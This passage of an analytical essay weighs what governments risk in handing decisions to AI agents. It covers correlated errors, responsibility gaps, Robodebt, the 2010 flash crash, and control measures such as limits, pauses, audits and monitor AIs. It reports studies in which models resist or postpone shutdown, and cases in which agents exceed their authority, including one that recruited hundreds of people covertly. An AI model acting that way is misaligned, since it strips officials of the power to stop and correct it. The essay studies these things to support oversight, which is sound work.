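These cases do not give a ministry a usable error rate. Most of them come from security tests, which ask an agent to break into computers, so an agent that goes too far there might behave well when it processes benefit claims. The British testers had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. In tests with faulty set-ups, the agents may have mistaken real organisations for part of the exercise. The public hears mainly about the runs that went wrong and does not know how many went right.

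Testing could also miss problems. A ministry might give an agent more access than it had in tests and leave it running for months, which would give rare failures more time to occur. The harm would be greater if the agent resisted correction.

Human officials exceed their authority too. In the 1980s, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had prohibited such support. The operation took a small group more than a year and ended after a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales. Nobody yet knows whether AI agents exceed their authority more often than officials do. But the Hugging Face case suggests that AI agents can do so in much larger numbers, since few officials could recruit 700 people to a secret operation in a few days.

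### One error in many offices

When officials work independently, they tend to make different mistakes. One caseworker may misread a medical certificate that her colleague in the next town understands. If 100 benefits offices adopt the same AI model and it misreads that kind of certificate, all 100 wrongly refuse the same kind of claimant. A claimant who appeals may lose again if the appeals office uses the model to summarise the file. Officials who compare results with other offices find that they match, and take this as a sign that the decisions are right.

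The average number of errors can hide the danger of many offices sharing one model. Suppose each of 100 government offices has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, one office fails each day, whether or not they share a model. If the failures are independent, more than ten offices will almost never fail on the same day. If every failure comes from a shared model, no office fails on 99% of days, but on three or four days a year all 100 fail together. Neighbouring offices can cover for a single failed office, but not if they have failed too.

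Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far a single error can spread. From 2015 the government used an automated method to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, and officials removed much of the human checking that earlier reviews of this kind involved. The method was simple arithmetic, far less sophisticated than a language model. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, which is wrong for anyone with irregular work. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

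Buying models from several suppliers would help only if the models made different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of language models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study by Jensen and colleagues suggests that the similarity depends on the question. Its eight models gave clearly different answers about escalation in 27 of 28 pairings. On whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, because nearly every answer was no. This agreement is harmless if the shared answer is right, but a government can't tell whether it is right from the agreement alone.

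When many organizations use the same model, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the model is better than each human it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). When employers judge applicants separately, one may notice a good candidate whom another has overlooked, but employers who all use the same algorithm overlook the same people. Each employer may gain by switching to the more accurate algorithm, yet employers as a group may end up with worse staff.

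There is still a good case for uniformity, because human officials who judge independently can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. At least one of these judges was probably making many errors, and this kind of diversity is hard to see as a safeguard. A shared model would treat similar applicants more alike, and any correction to it would apply everywhere it was used.

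A shared model may be the better choice for asylum claims if it has a low error rate and somebody checks for patterns in its refusals. It is a worse choice where failing everywhere at once would be catastrophic. A country might accept an occasional control system failure at one power station, for example, but not a fault that shuts down every station in the same minute.

### Harm without anyone to blame

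After a serious mistake, people usually want to know who was responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it, and the makers and users of a learning machine may meet neither condition.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers can say they warned buyers that the system might act unpredictably. The commander can say he never ordered an attack on prisoners and could not have predicted one. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

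The same thing could happen less visibly in a civilian ministry. A minister authorises a system to decide which families social workers should visit. For reasons nobody can reconstruct, the system gives low priority to a family it should have put first, and a child dies. The supplier points out that the ministry chose how to use the system. The ministry had relied on the supplier's test results, and the minister had followed the ministry's advice. If each of them acted reasonably, punishing any of them would be unfair.

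Often, however, somebody did act unreasonably. A commander who releases a weapon he knows is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk even if he could not have foreseen a particular death, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is to blame even if he did not know whom it would bite. Jensen and colleagues have published their finding that models give inconsistent answers about nuclear weapons, so an official who relied on such a model without further checks could hardly claim to be surprised by an erratic recommendation.

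Robodebt also suggests that investigators can find the people responsible for an automated system. A royal commission reported in 2023 that lawyers had told officials before the scheme began that it would probably be unlawful without a change in legislation. The commission strongly criticised several former ministers and senior public servants by name. It could do this because people had made the important choices and left records of them.

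Human decision-makers also avoid blame. The US Navy disciplined nobody for the attack on the Iranian airliner, and later gave the captain of the *Vincennes* a medal for his service in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Human approval also did not settle who was to blame for what happened at the Minab school. A responsibility gap is a loss only if someone would otherwise have been held responsible, which often does not happen in war.

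An AI system can cause harm even when everyone involved was careful. Governments already compensate people for some harms of this kind without proof of fault, as the United States has done for injuries from certain vaccines since the 1980s. This could work for a wrongly refused benefit, because the claimant mainly needs the money, but it seems inadequate for a wrongful killing, where the family may want someone to admit guilt.

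Suppose an automated system would reduce wrongful deaths in a military campaign from 100 to 50, but nobody could fairly be blamed for any of the 50. It would be hard to justify letting the other 50 people die just so that a court could convict somebody. But blame also gives officials a reason to prevent further deaths. If nobody's career suffers when the system kills the wrong person, the army may never try to reduce these deaths, and may not notice if they start to rise. A government could restore some of that incentive by holding a named minister responsible for the system's overall record, even when no single death was the minister's fault.

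## Why a transfer of power may be hard to reverse

Making a minister answer for a system's record achieves little if the minister cannot stop using the system. The obstacles to stopping are mostly practical, since the law usually lets an agency end a contract, a president withdraw a pre-delegation and a parliament repeal an act. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that organisations give control away one delegation at a time. They distinguish technical control, where someone could stop a system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A government could have an off switch for every system it uses and still lack institutional control.

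### Staff, speed and information

Suppose a benefits office has 30 experienced caseworkers when it hands its claims to an AI system and stops hiring. If a fifth of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, about ten are left after five years and three after ten. If each of them can train two recruits in two years, an office that starts rebuilding in year five has 30 caseworkers again by year seven. If it waits until year ten, rebuilding takes about four years, and once the last caseworker leaves, nobody is left to train recruits. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debt" and warns that cutting junior jobs removes the way people become experts.

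The people who stay may also get worse at the work. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the drop. A government could look for the same decline by giving officials a sample of cases to decide unaided each year, though unfilled junior posts would be an earlier sign of it.

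Other organisations also adapt to the system's speed. The housing department may come to expect same-day decisions, and the treasury may close the loan fund that supported people while they waited. Each change is sensible, but together they make a pause much more harmful than it would have been in the first year. If the office decides 2,000 claims a day with AI and could decide 200 without it, each day of a pause adds 1,800 claims to the backlog. Signs of this dependence would be deadlines that only a machine can meet and a manual procedure that nobody has updated.

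Rivalry makes a pause riskier, because a government that stops to check its systems may fall behind one that does not. Officials would probably agree that a pause is desirable, but only commit to one if everyone else paused too. Leaders of AI companies took roughly this position in September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

A minister may also have no independent way to tell whether anything is wrong. If the AI system sorts the complaints, counts the errors and writes the monthly report, she has to judge the system on evidence it has prepared. The clearest sign would be that nobody in the ministry can estimate the error rate without the system. Even engineers with direct access can miss a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's staff saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

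### Whether AI systems accept being stopped

An AI system might resist correction even if it does not care about its own survival. Suppose it expects a result worth U to it if it keeps running and P if someone stops it. The chance that someone stops it is g, and it could take some action to reduce that chance to f. By doing so it gains

(g − f) × (U − P),

which is positive whenever U is larger than P. A system that aims to clear a queue of claims will clear more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems of this kind. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even at a cost.

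The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an AI agent's reason to keep running supports predictions of catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these could outweigh its reason to keep running. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Whether an AI system has such a goal depends on its training, so the question is partly empirical.

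The best-known experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three leading models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment. It attributed the model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

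Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much from Schlatter's results. The test had no serious stakes and used only one task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions eliminated that resistance.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, answers some of these objections. It inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of programming and other computer work, and gave the models a way to verify that a request came from the authorised operator. The test used three collections of sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each session. Across seven models, the rates of non-compliance on the three collections were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. The highest rate for any one model on a single collection was 11.7%. In the collection drawn from real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed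 that the request was genuine.

Current models usually stop when an authorised person tells them to. When they don't, the failures look more like misplaced diligence than self-preservation, since many models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished, though these explanations may not reveal the real cause. Some failures involved hardly any resistance. In about 18% of the failures in the developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

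Even a low rate could matter to a large user. At 1.4%, a ministry with 10,000 agents would have about 140 that carried on after the first request. Officials could repeat the request or cut off the agents' access, but they would first have to notice, and most of the non-compliant models in the two benchmark collections simply kept working. No catastrophe was at stake in the test, so Thorstad's first objection still applies. The test could also understate the problem, because models may recognise a test and behave better.

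Making models stop more readily is also dangerous, because a government's enemies could shut down systems that stop for anyone. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of verifying stop requests and hid fake ones in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while the model with the worst record on genuine requests obeyed none.

### The "Gradual Disempowerment" argument

People might lose power over the state even if every AI system obeyed every request to stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for this. Their argument has six claims:

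1. Large systems such as governments and economies serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing about them guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without intending to, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
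5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will lose any real influence over resources and events. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe.

For states, the second claim matters most. Governments have needed workers to pay taxes, soldiers and police to obey orders, and officials to apply the law. This gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it neglects schools and hospitals and wages fall by 10%, it loses 7% of its revenue. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the government loses only 1% when the same neglect lowers wages by 10%.

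Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and can more easily ignore its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped autocrats stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) found no such general tendency over the long run. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work or fight. So states have other reasons to serve people besides needing their labour, though nobody has observed a state that needed almost no human labour.

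Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the change and use one system to correct another, this can shift the problem to the second system. If a state taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their wages, it solves an economic problem but leaves those citizens dependent on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the convincing scenarios either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as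 either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good because people are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit replied that a government's AI systems would probably be aligned to the institution and not to the person at its head. His example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in it. If the systems served a president personally, he argued, a republic would turn into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist that. One of his co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over. Davidson asked why leaders who saw this coming would not change the systems'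 goals.

The example of English kings supports Kulveit's point about formal authority better than his point about gradualness, because the kings could see they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to the whole theory. He argues that the theory's feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and that it leaves out the organised opposition that usually accompanies a large change in technology.

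Davidson's criticism is less reassuring than it sounds about whether people could take power back from AI. If a few leaders keep control of the systems while everyone else loses influence, only those leaders can reverse the transfer.

### Does owning better software take power away?

AI Impacts counters that people do not usually lose power by having superior software, and this is true of much government software. No official could calculate a country's income tax by hand, yet finance ministers still control taxation.

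Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system must also pursue compatible goals. These requirements help to explain why tax software is harmless. Parliament can change a tax rate every year, an accountant can check anyone's tax bill against the published rules, and the program has no discretion that could drift from the law.

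An AI system that judges who is disabled enough for a benefit might meet only the first condition. Parliament could still announce a new goal, but officials might depend on the system itself to find out whether it was pursuing that goal. Even if they found that it was not, they could decide only 200 claims a day without it. Governments also often rent such software, and the supplier might have aims of its own. The AI Impacts objection therefore seems right about software that people can check and replace, but it does not show that people would keep control of software they can neither check nor do without.

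Who possesses the software also matters. Britain's state-owned Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon that wrongly showed money missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, largely on the basis of Horizon's figures. Horizon was not superior to anyone, and the Post Office kept its power over the system while branch managers lost power because they could not inspect it and had to make up the shortfalls it reported.

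### How Australia stopped Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a rare case of a government automating decisions about hundreds of thousands of people and later abandoning the automation. When tax records differed from the income a claimant had reported, the system sent a letter asking for evidence, such as old payslips. If the claimant didn't supply it, the system averaged their annual income across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases officials had previously investigated in a year.

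| Date | Objection or event | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging is probably unlawful without new legislation | Starts a pilot in 2015 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Claimants, staff and newspapers report false debts | Defends the scheme |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Neither appeals nor stops averaging |
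| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticises the scheme's fairness but does not settle its legality | Makes changes and continues |
| May 2019 | Voters re-elect the government | Continues |
| November 2019 | Deanna Amato's case reaches the Federal Court | Concedes that her debt had no lawful basis and stops relying on averaging alone |
| May 2020 | A class action is under way | Announces refunds |

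The government took nearly three years to stop after the public outcry, and about five years after its own lawyers warned it. The judge who approved the class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides the refunds, the government paid A$112 million in the settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

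Individual appeals had failed for years to force the change before a court case did. The tribunal did not publish rulings like Carney's, so other claimants could not rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the government cancelled it, leaving her little to dispute. The public legal-aid body that supported her also supported Amato, whose case ended with a concession that applied to everyone in Amato's position.

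### Courts, newspapers and elections after a wider handover

Robodebt partly supports Jedlička, since people noticed the harm and organised against it. It also supports Davidson's hope that society can respond to problems as they emerge, though the response was slow. But Robodebt was easier to reverse than a wider handover might be, because anyone with payslips could show that its arithmetic was wrong and no essential service depended on it. Stopping the scheme cost the government money but didn't interrupt anyone's pension.

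Courts would probably remain independent for some time after a wider handover, but their orders could become harder to carry out. A judge who found that the system paying every pension was unlawful could hardly shut it down immediately if no staff could take over. She might suspend her order for a year, and the government might use that year to legalise the system. A faster system would also make more decisions before a court could rule. If it worked ten times as fast as Robodebt, it would make as many decisions during a three-year court battle as Robodebt would have made in thirty years.

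Newspapers relied on claimants and on agency staff who saw false debts going out and complained to their managers, their union and journalists. In an office with hardly any staff, few people could do this. But AI systems can keep much fuller records than officials do, and a journalist or auditor might learn more from those records than from any whistleblower, if the law gave outsiders access to them.

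Elections did not stop Robodebt. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and in 2019 they re-elected the government that ran it. The government elected in 2022 set up the royal commission that named those responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, suggests that voters could prevent disempowerment by banning AI from critical sectors, or by letting AI-run companies grow only as they prove trustworthy. This would be easiest before a sector depends on AI, when a ban would cause little disruption, but few people would see the need for one then.

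Officials can also check power by refusing or delaying orders, and a handover to AI removes this check more directly than any other. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that if a president ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials would probably question the order and delay carrying it out, which keeps power from concentrating in one person. AI systems built for complete obedience would do neither. The Robodebt officials could have refused or delayed but mostly did not, even after their own lawyers warned them, so this check is weaker in practice than in principle. Still, replacing officials with software that always obeys would make bad orders easier to carry out. If the software could refuse, someone would have to decide which orders it may refuse.

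## Keeping control without approving every decision

If people cannot approve each action an AI system takes, a government can still decide what the system may do, when it must stop, how long its authority lasts and who takes over if it loses that authority. Most of these controls are older than AI. Each misses some kinds of failure, so a government would normally need several at once.

### Operating limits

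According to War on the Rocks, automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that a person has set in advance. Such limits can restrict the place, the hours, the type of target or the number of acts. Officials may spend months drafting them without delaying the system when it acts.

Numerical limits work even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. Suppose a benefits system may stop at most 50 payments a day without approval, and a faulty update makes it try to stop 2,000. It stops 50, and the other 1,950 wait for a caseworker, who will notice the queue. But a fault that wrongly stops 40 payments a day stays within the limit and could continue for years. Limits also don't prevent harm that builds up from permitted acts, such as when two navies' boats keep returning each other's fire as their rules allow.

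Limits that officials set before a crisis may suit it poorly. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered anti-radar missiles worldwide, not just the threat in Iraq. Planners could have narrowed the criteria before the war, but the battery's crew had little time to question them once the jet appeared on the screen.

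One remedy is to let a named official change the limits in an emergency, but exceptions can accumulate. Suppose an agency grants one exception a month, each covering a random 2% of cases, and never withdraws any. After three years, about 52% of cases fall under at least one exception, although nobody decided to abandon the limits. If each exception expires after six months, the share never exceeds about 11%.

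### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An automatic pause stops a system when something measurable, such as a price, passes a threshold. The best-documented example lasted five seconds and is described in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the regulator of futures trading.

Fears about Greek debt had been pushing share prices down all day, and by mid-afternoon the main American indices were more than 4% below the previous day's close. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

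At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using human traders as well as several programs.

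High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They seldom hold what they buy for long, and by 2:41 they were selling too. They then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

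The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Standing offers to buy dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software calculated that further sales could set off a cascade and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. Selling pressure eased and buyers came in. CME Group testified later that month that trading resumed at about 1,056.50 and the price reached 1,097 in the next three minutes.

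Many individual shares did worse. Trading firms had built pauses into their software, and the fall triggered them at about the same time. Each pause was prudent because it let the firm's staff check prices before risking more money. But with so many firms absent, some shares had almost no buyers. Orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms posted at absurd prices because they had to quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

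The regulators concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. CME Group, which has an interest in crediting its own pause, claimed that the pause ultimately led to the rally, but bargain hunters might have arrived anyway after such a steep fall. The causes of the crash are still in dispute. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded much as they had on the three days before. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to fill. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

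Five seconds is too short for anyone to study a market, so if the pause worked, it was mostly by interrupting a loop between machines, under a rule people had written beforehand. The fund's program also followed a rule, a target of 9% of trading volume, but high volume that day did not mean there were many buyers.

### How far markets resemble war or government

Even in markets, a pause is hard to design. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The SEC supported a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved more than 10% in five minutes. The later rule, described in FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, allows trades only within a band around the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds,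 trading generally stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 this rule stopped trading almost 1,300 times, and the prices of some investment funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price those shares.

China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new system halted all share trading after a 5% fall, which happened on two of the first four days, according to MIT Sloan. The authorities then abolished it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation called the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt as prices approach a known threshold, making the halt more likely. In its model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise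 the market and delayed price discovery. Other research on the same days found no magnet effect.

Pauses are much less useful in war than in a market. An exchange can stop every trader at once, but nobody can do this to two navies, and if only one navy pauses its systems, the other may use the time to attack. Buyers and sellers also both gain from an orderly market, while an enemy gains from its opponent's paralysis. And exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening, but a missile strike can't be undone.

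Civil government is a closer match. A tax office can pause its own system without fear of attack, and it can repay money it has wrongly collected. But governments could also repeat the problem with the private pauses of 2010. Suppose the benefits, housing and loan offices all set their systems to pause after a suspicious surge in claims. A flood that destroyed 10,000 homes would cause such a surge, and all three systems would pause when people most needed them.

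### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

A government can let a system act alone when officials can reverse its mistakes, and require approval when they cannot. This gives reviewers more time for the decisions that cannot be reversed. A caseworker who reviews 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If only 20 need her approval, she has 24 minutes for each.

Reserving decisions in this way catches single, grave errors that a reviewer can recognise, but misses a series of small acts that add up to something irreversible. Caputo suggests that an AI could distribute a company's safety-testing resources, with a person signing off on huge shifts. A tax authority might apply the same rule to assigning its inspectors, but ten shifts of 2% can move as many people as one shift of 20%. The threshold therefore has to cover the total over a month or a year as well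 as each shift.

It can also be unclear which decisions are irreversible. If officials wrongly stop a family's benefit for six weeks, they can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. People should draw up the list of irreversible acts, because a system that classifies its own acts also determines when to ask for approval. War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree on which judgments must stay human before those governments fully integrate AI into targeting. It accepts that these limits could change as AI improves, though not all at the same pace.

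### Authority that expires

A sunset clause ends a system's authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It adds no delay to individual decisions, and the renewal debate might take the legislature a few days a year. It works well against problems that develop slowly, such as a use that has spread beyond its purpose, or a secret authorisation like Eisenhower's that passes from one president to the next by default. It does not prevent harm that occurs before the date.

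Expiry dates have sometimes worked, but one in the US Patriot Act was of little use until legislators and voters knew how the government was using the power it covered. Congress passed the act after the attacks of September 2001 and set an end date for several surveillance powers, including one that the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed this power repeatedly while most of the public, and probably many legislators, did not know about the bulk collection, which a leak revealed in 2013. At the next renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the expanded power lapse because the two chambers and the president could not agree.

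A renewal vote also offers no real choice if a "no" would stop every pension in the country. On the expiry date, the law could instead return the system to narrower limits. For example, the system might still pay existing pensioners but no longer refuse new claims by itself. The same limits could take effect whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model. Caputo's proposal on software updates would then apply by default, without a lawsuit.

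### Practising the switch-off

The people who would take over from an AI system need practice. In 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, which it had dropped in the age of satellite navigation. A ministry could similarly switch its system off for one day each quarter and have staff decide claims by hand.

If the office decides 2,000 claims a day with AI and 200 without, four days a year without AI would delay 7,200 claims. A system with spare capacity could clear these fairly quickly, so the delay seems worth accepting to find out that staff can really decide only 120 claims a day, or that nobody has the password for the old records. The drill should also cover the legal questions of who may order the switch-off, whom they must tell and which contract allows it. Officials can rehearse this in hours, but may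 need weeks to work it out during a scandal.

Such drills reveal missing staff, lost skills and forgotten dependencies. A minister still has to judge when to stop a system, which Wiener thought was the harder part. Managers may also schedule drills for quiet days, when they disrupt the least work and reveal the least.

### Audits of omissions and deliberate delays

Most audits examine what a system produced. Niu proposes also auditing what it left out. For each important decision, the system would log the documents it used, those it found but rejected, and the passages it cut because the file was too long. It would give a standard reason for each omission, such as "too old" or "duplicate". In the benefits office, the log would show that the system had cut page 40, which held the letter explaining the claim.

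An auditor can check a sample of these logs later, without delaying the decisions. If the system drops a relevant document in 3% of refusals, an auditor who checks 200 refusals will find six such cases on average, and almost certainly at least one. If the fault affects one refusal in 1,000, she has only an 18% chance of seeing it in the same sample. She will also miss anything the system never found. At Minab, the analyst's note about the school was in an unconnected database, so a log of rejected documents would not have listed it.

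Logs also help investigators after a disaster. War on the Rocks notes that when the US military reviewed its mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not learn from an AI system's error in the same way if nobody could follow how it had chosen the target.

Niu also wants deliberate delays before grave decisions. The software would not accept an approval until the official had requested more evidence, inspected the sources or written down her reasons. He proposes attaching a counter-argument to every important recommendation and recording how the official answered it. Niu has not tested these ideas on officials, but a related experiment offers some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice.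 People followed wrong advice less often when the design forced them to think, for example by making them choose before they saw the advice. They also liked these designs least, so a ministry that chose software by staff preference would probably reject them.

A delay achieves nothing if the official doesn't use it to review the recommendation. But requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals removes one reason officials approve without proper review, which is that refusing takes more work. If either answer takes 15 minutes, a caseworker can handle 32 recommendations a day, so the requirement is practical only for decisions that the law already reserves for people. It catches careless approvals, but not errors that the available evidence doesn't reveal. Niu expects that competing firms will seldom slow themselves down voluntarily, so he would put the requirement into regulation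 and public contracts.

### AI systems that help people oversee

According to The Cipher Brief, having human reviewers redo an AI's work loses much of the benefit of using AI, but there is little point in having reviewers who don't redo it. A second AI system could partly avoid this problem by redoing the work at little expense and sending people only the cases where the two systems disagree.

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 50 are wrong. A second system flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the good recommendations. A caseworker now has about 88 files to read instead of 1,000, with five and a half minutes for each, and 40 of them contain errors. But if the second system shares most of the first one's weaknesses, it might flag only 15 errors. The other 35 would take effect without human review, even though the office might feel safer than before.

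This kind of help could extend well beyond a benefits office. War on the Rocks suggests a "live red team", an AI that continuously challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could also point out relevant precedents and allies' sensitivities. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that new laws alone could not restrain an executive branch equipped with superintelligent AI. He wants legislatures and courts to use AI to expand their own oversight, with people still in charge. He seems right about the imbalance, because a parliamentary committee with 12 staff, whatever its legal powers, cannot examine a million ministry decisions a week.

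Somebody then has to check the second system. A third system would need checking too, but people can test the second without repeating all its work. They can plant known errors, as they would to test human reviewers, and read a random sample of the files it passed. It also matters who runs the second system, because a minister who controls both can have it made less critical. Niu would give an independent office the power to block a system's release, and would judge the office's independence by whether it had ever delayed or blocked one.

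### Resilience that buys time

A government can reduce the harm from waiting instead of speeding up the decision. In the network example from the delegation test, review was worth keeping when delay cost $1,000 a minute but not when it cost $5,000. If good backups cut the cost from $5,000 to $1,000 a minute, the government can restore the review and gain $20,000 per decision. At 1,000 such decisions a year, this benefit alone would justify spending up to $20 million a year on the backups.

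Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike also give a president more time to decide. Submarines at sea, which are hard for an enemy to find, carry a large share of America's deployed warheads. But they will give a president little extra time unless communications and someone with the legal authority to give the order also survive. Civil governments can prepare in a similar way. Estonia keeps copies of its most important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, so an attack on servers at home would not erase them.

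Resilience takes years to build, so a government cannot improvise it in a crisis. It also doesn't catch errors by itself. A president who has an extra hour to decide but relies on a false intelligence report may spend that hour planning the wrong attack. However, an enemy gains much less from knowing about a government's resilience than from knowing about an automatic pause.

### A national cyber-defence system

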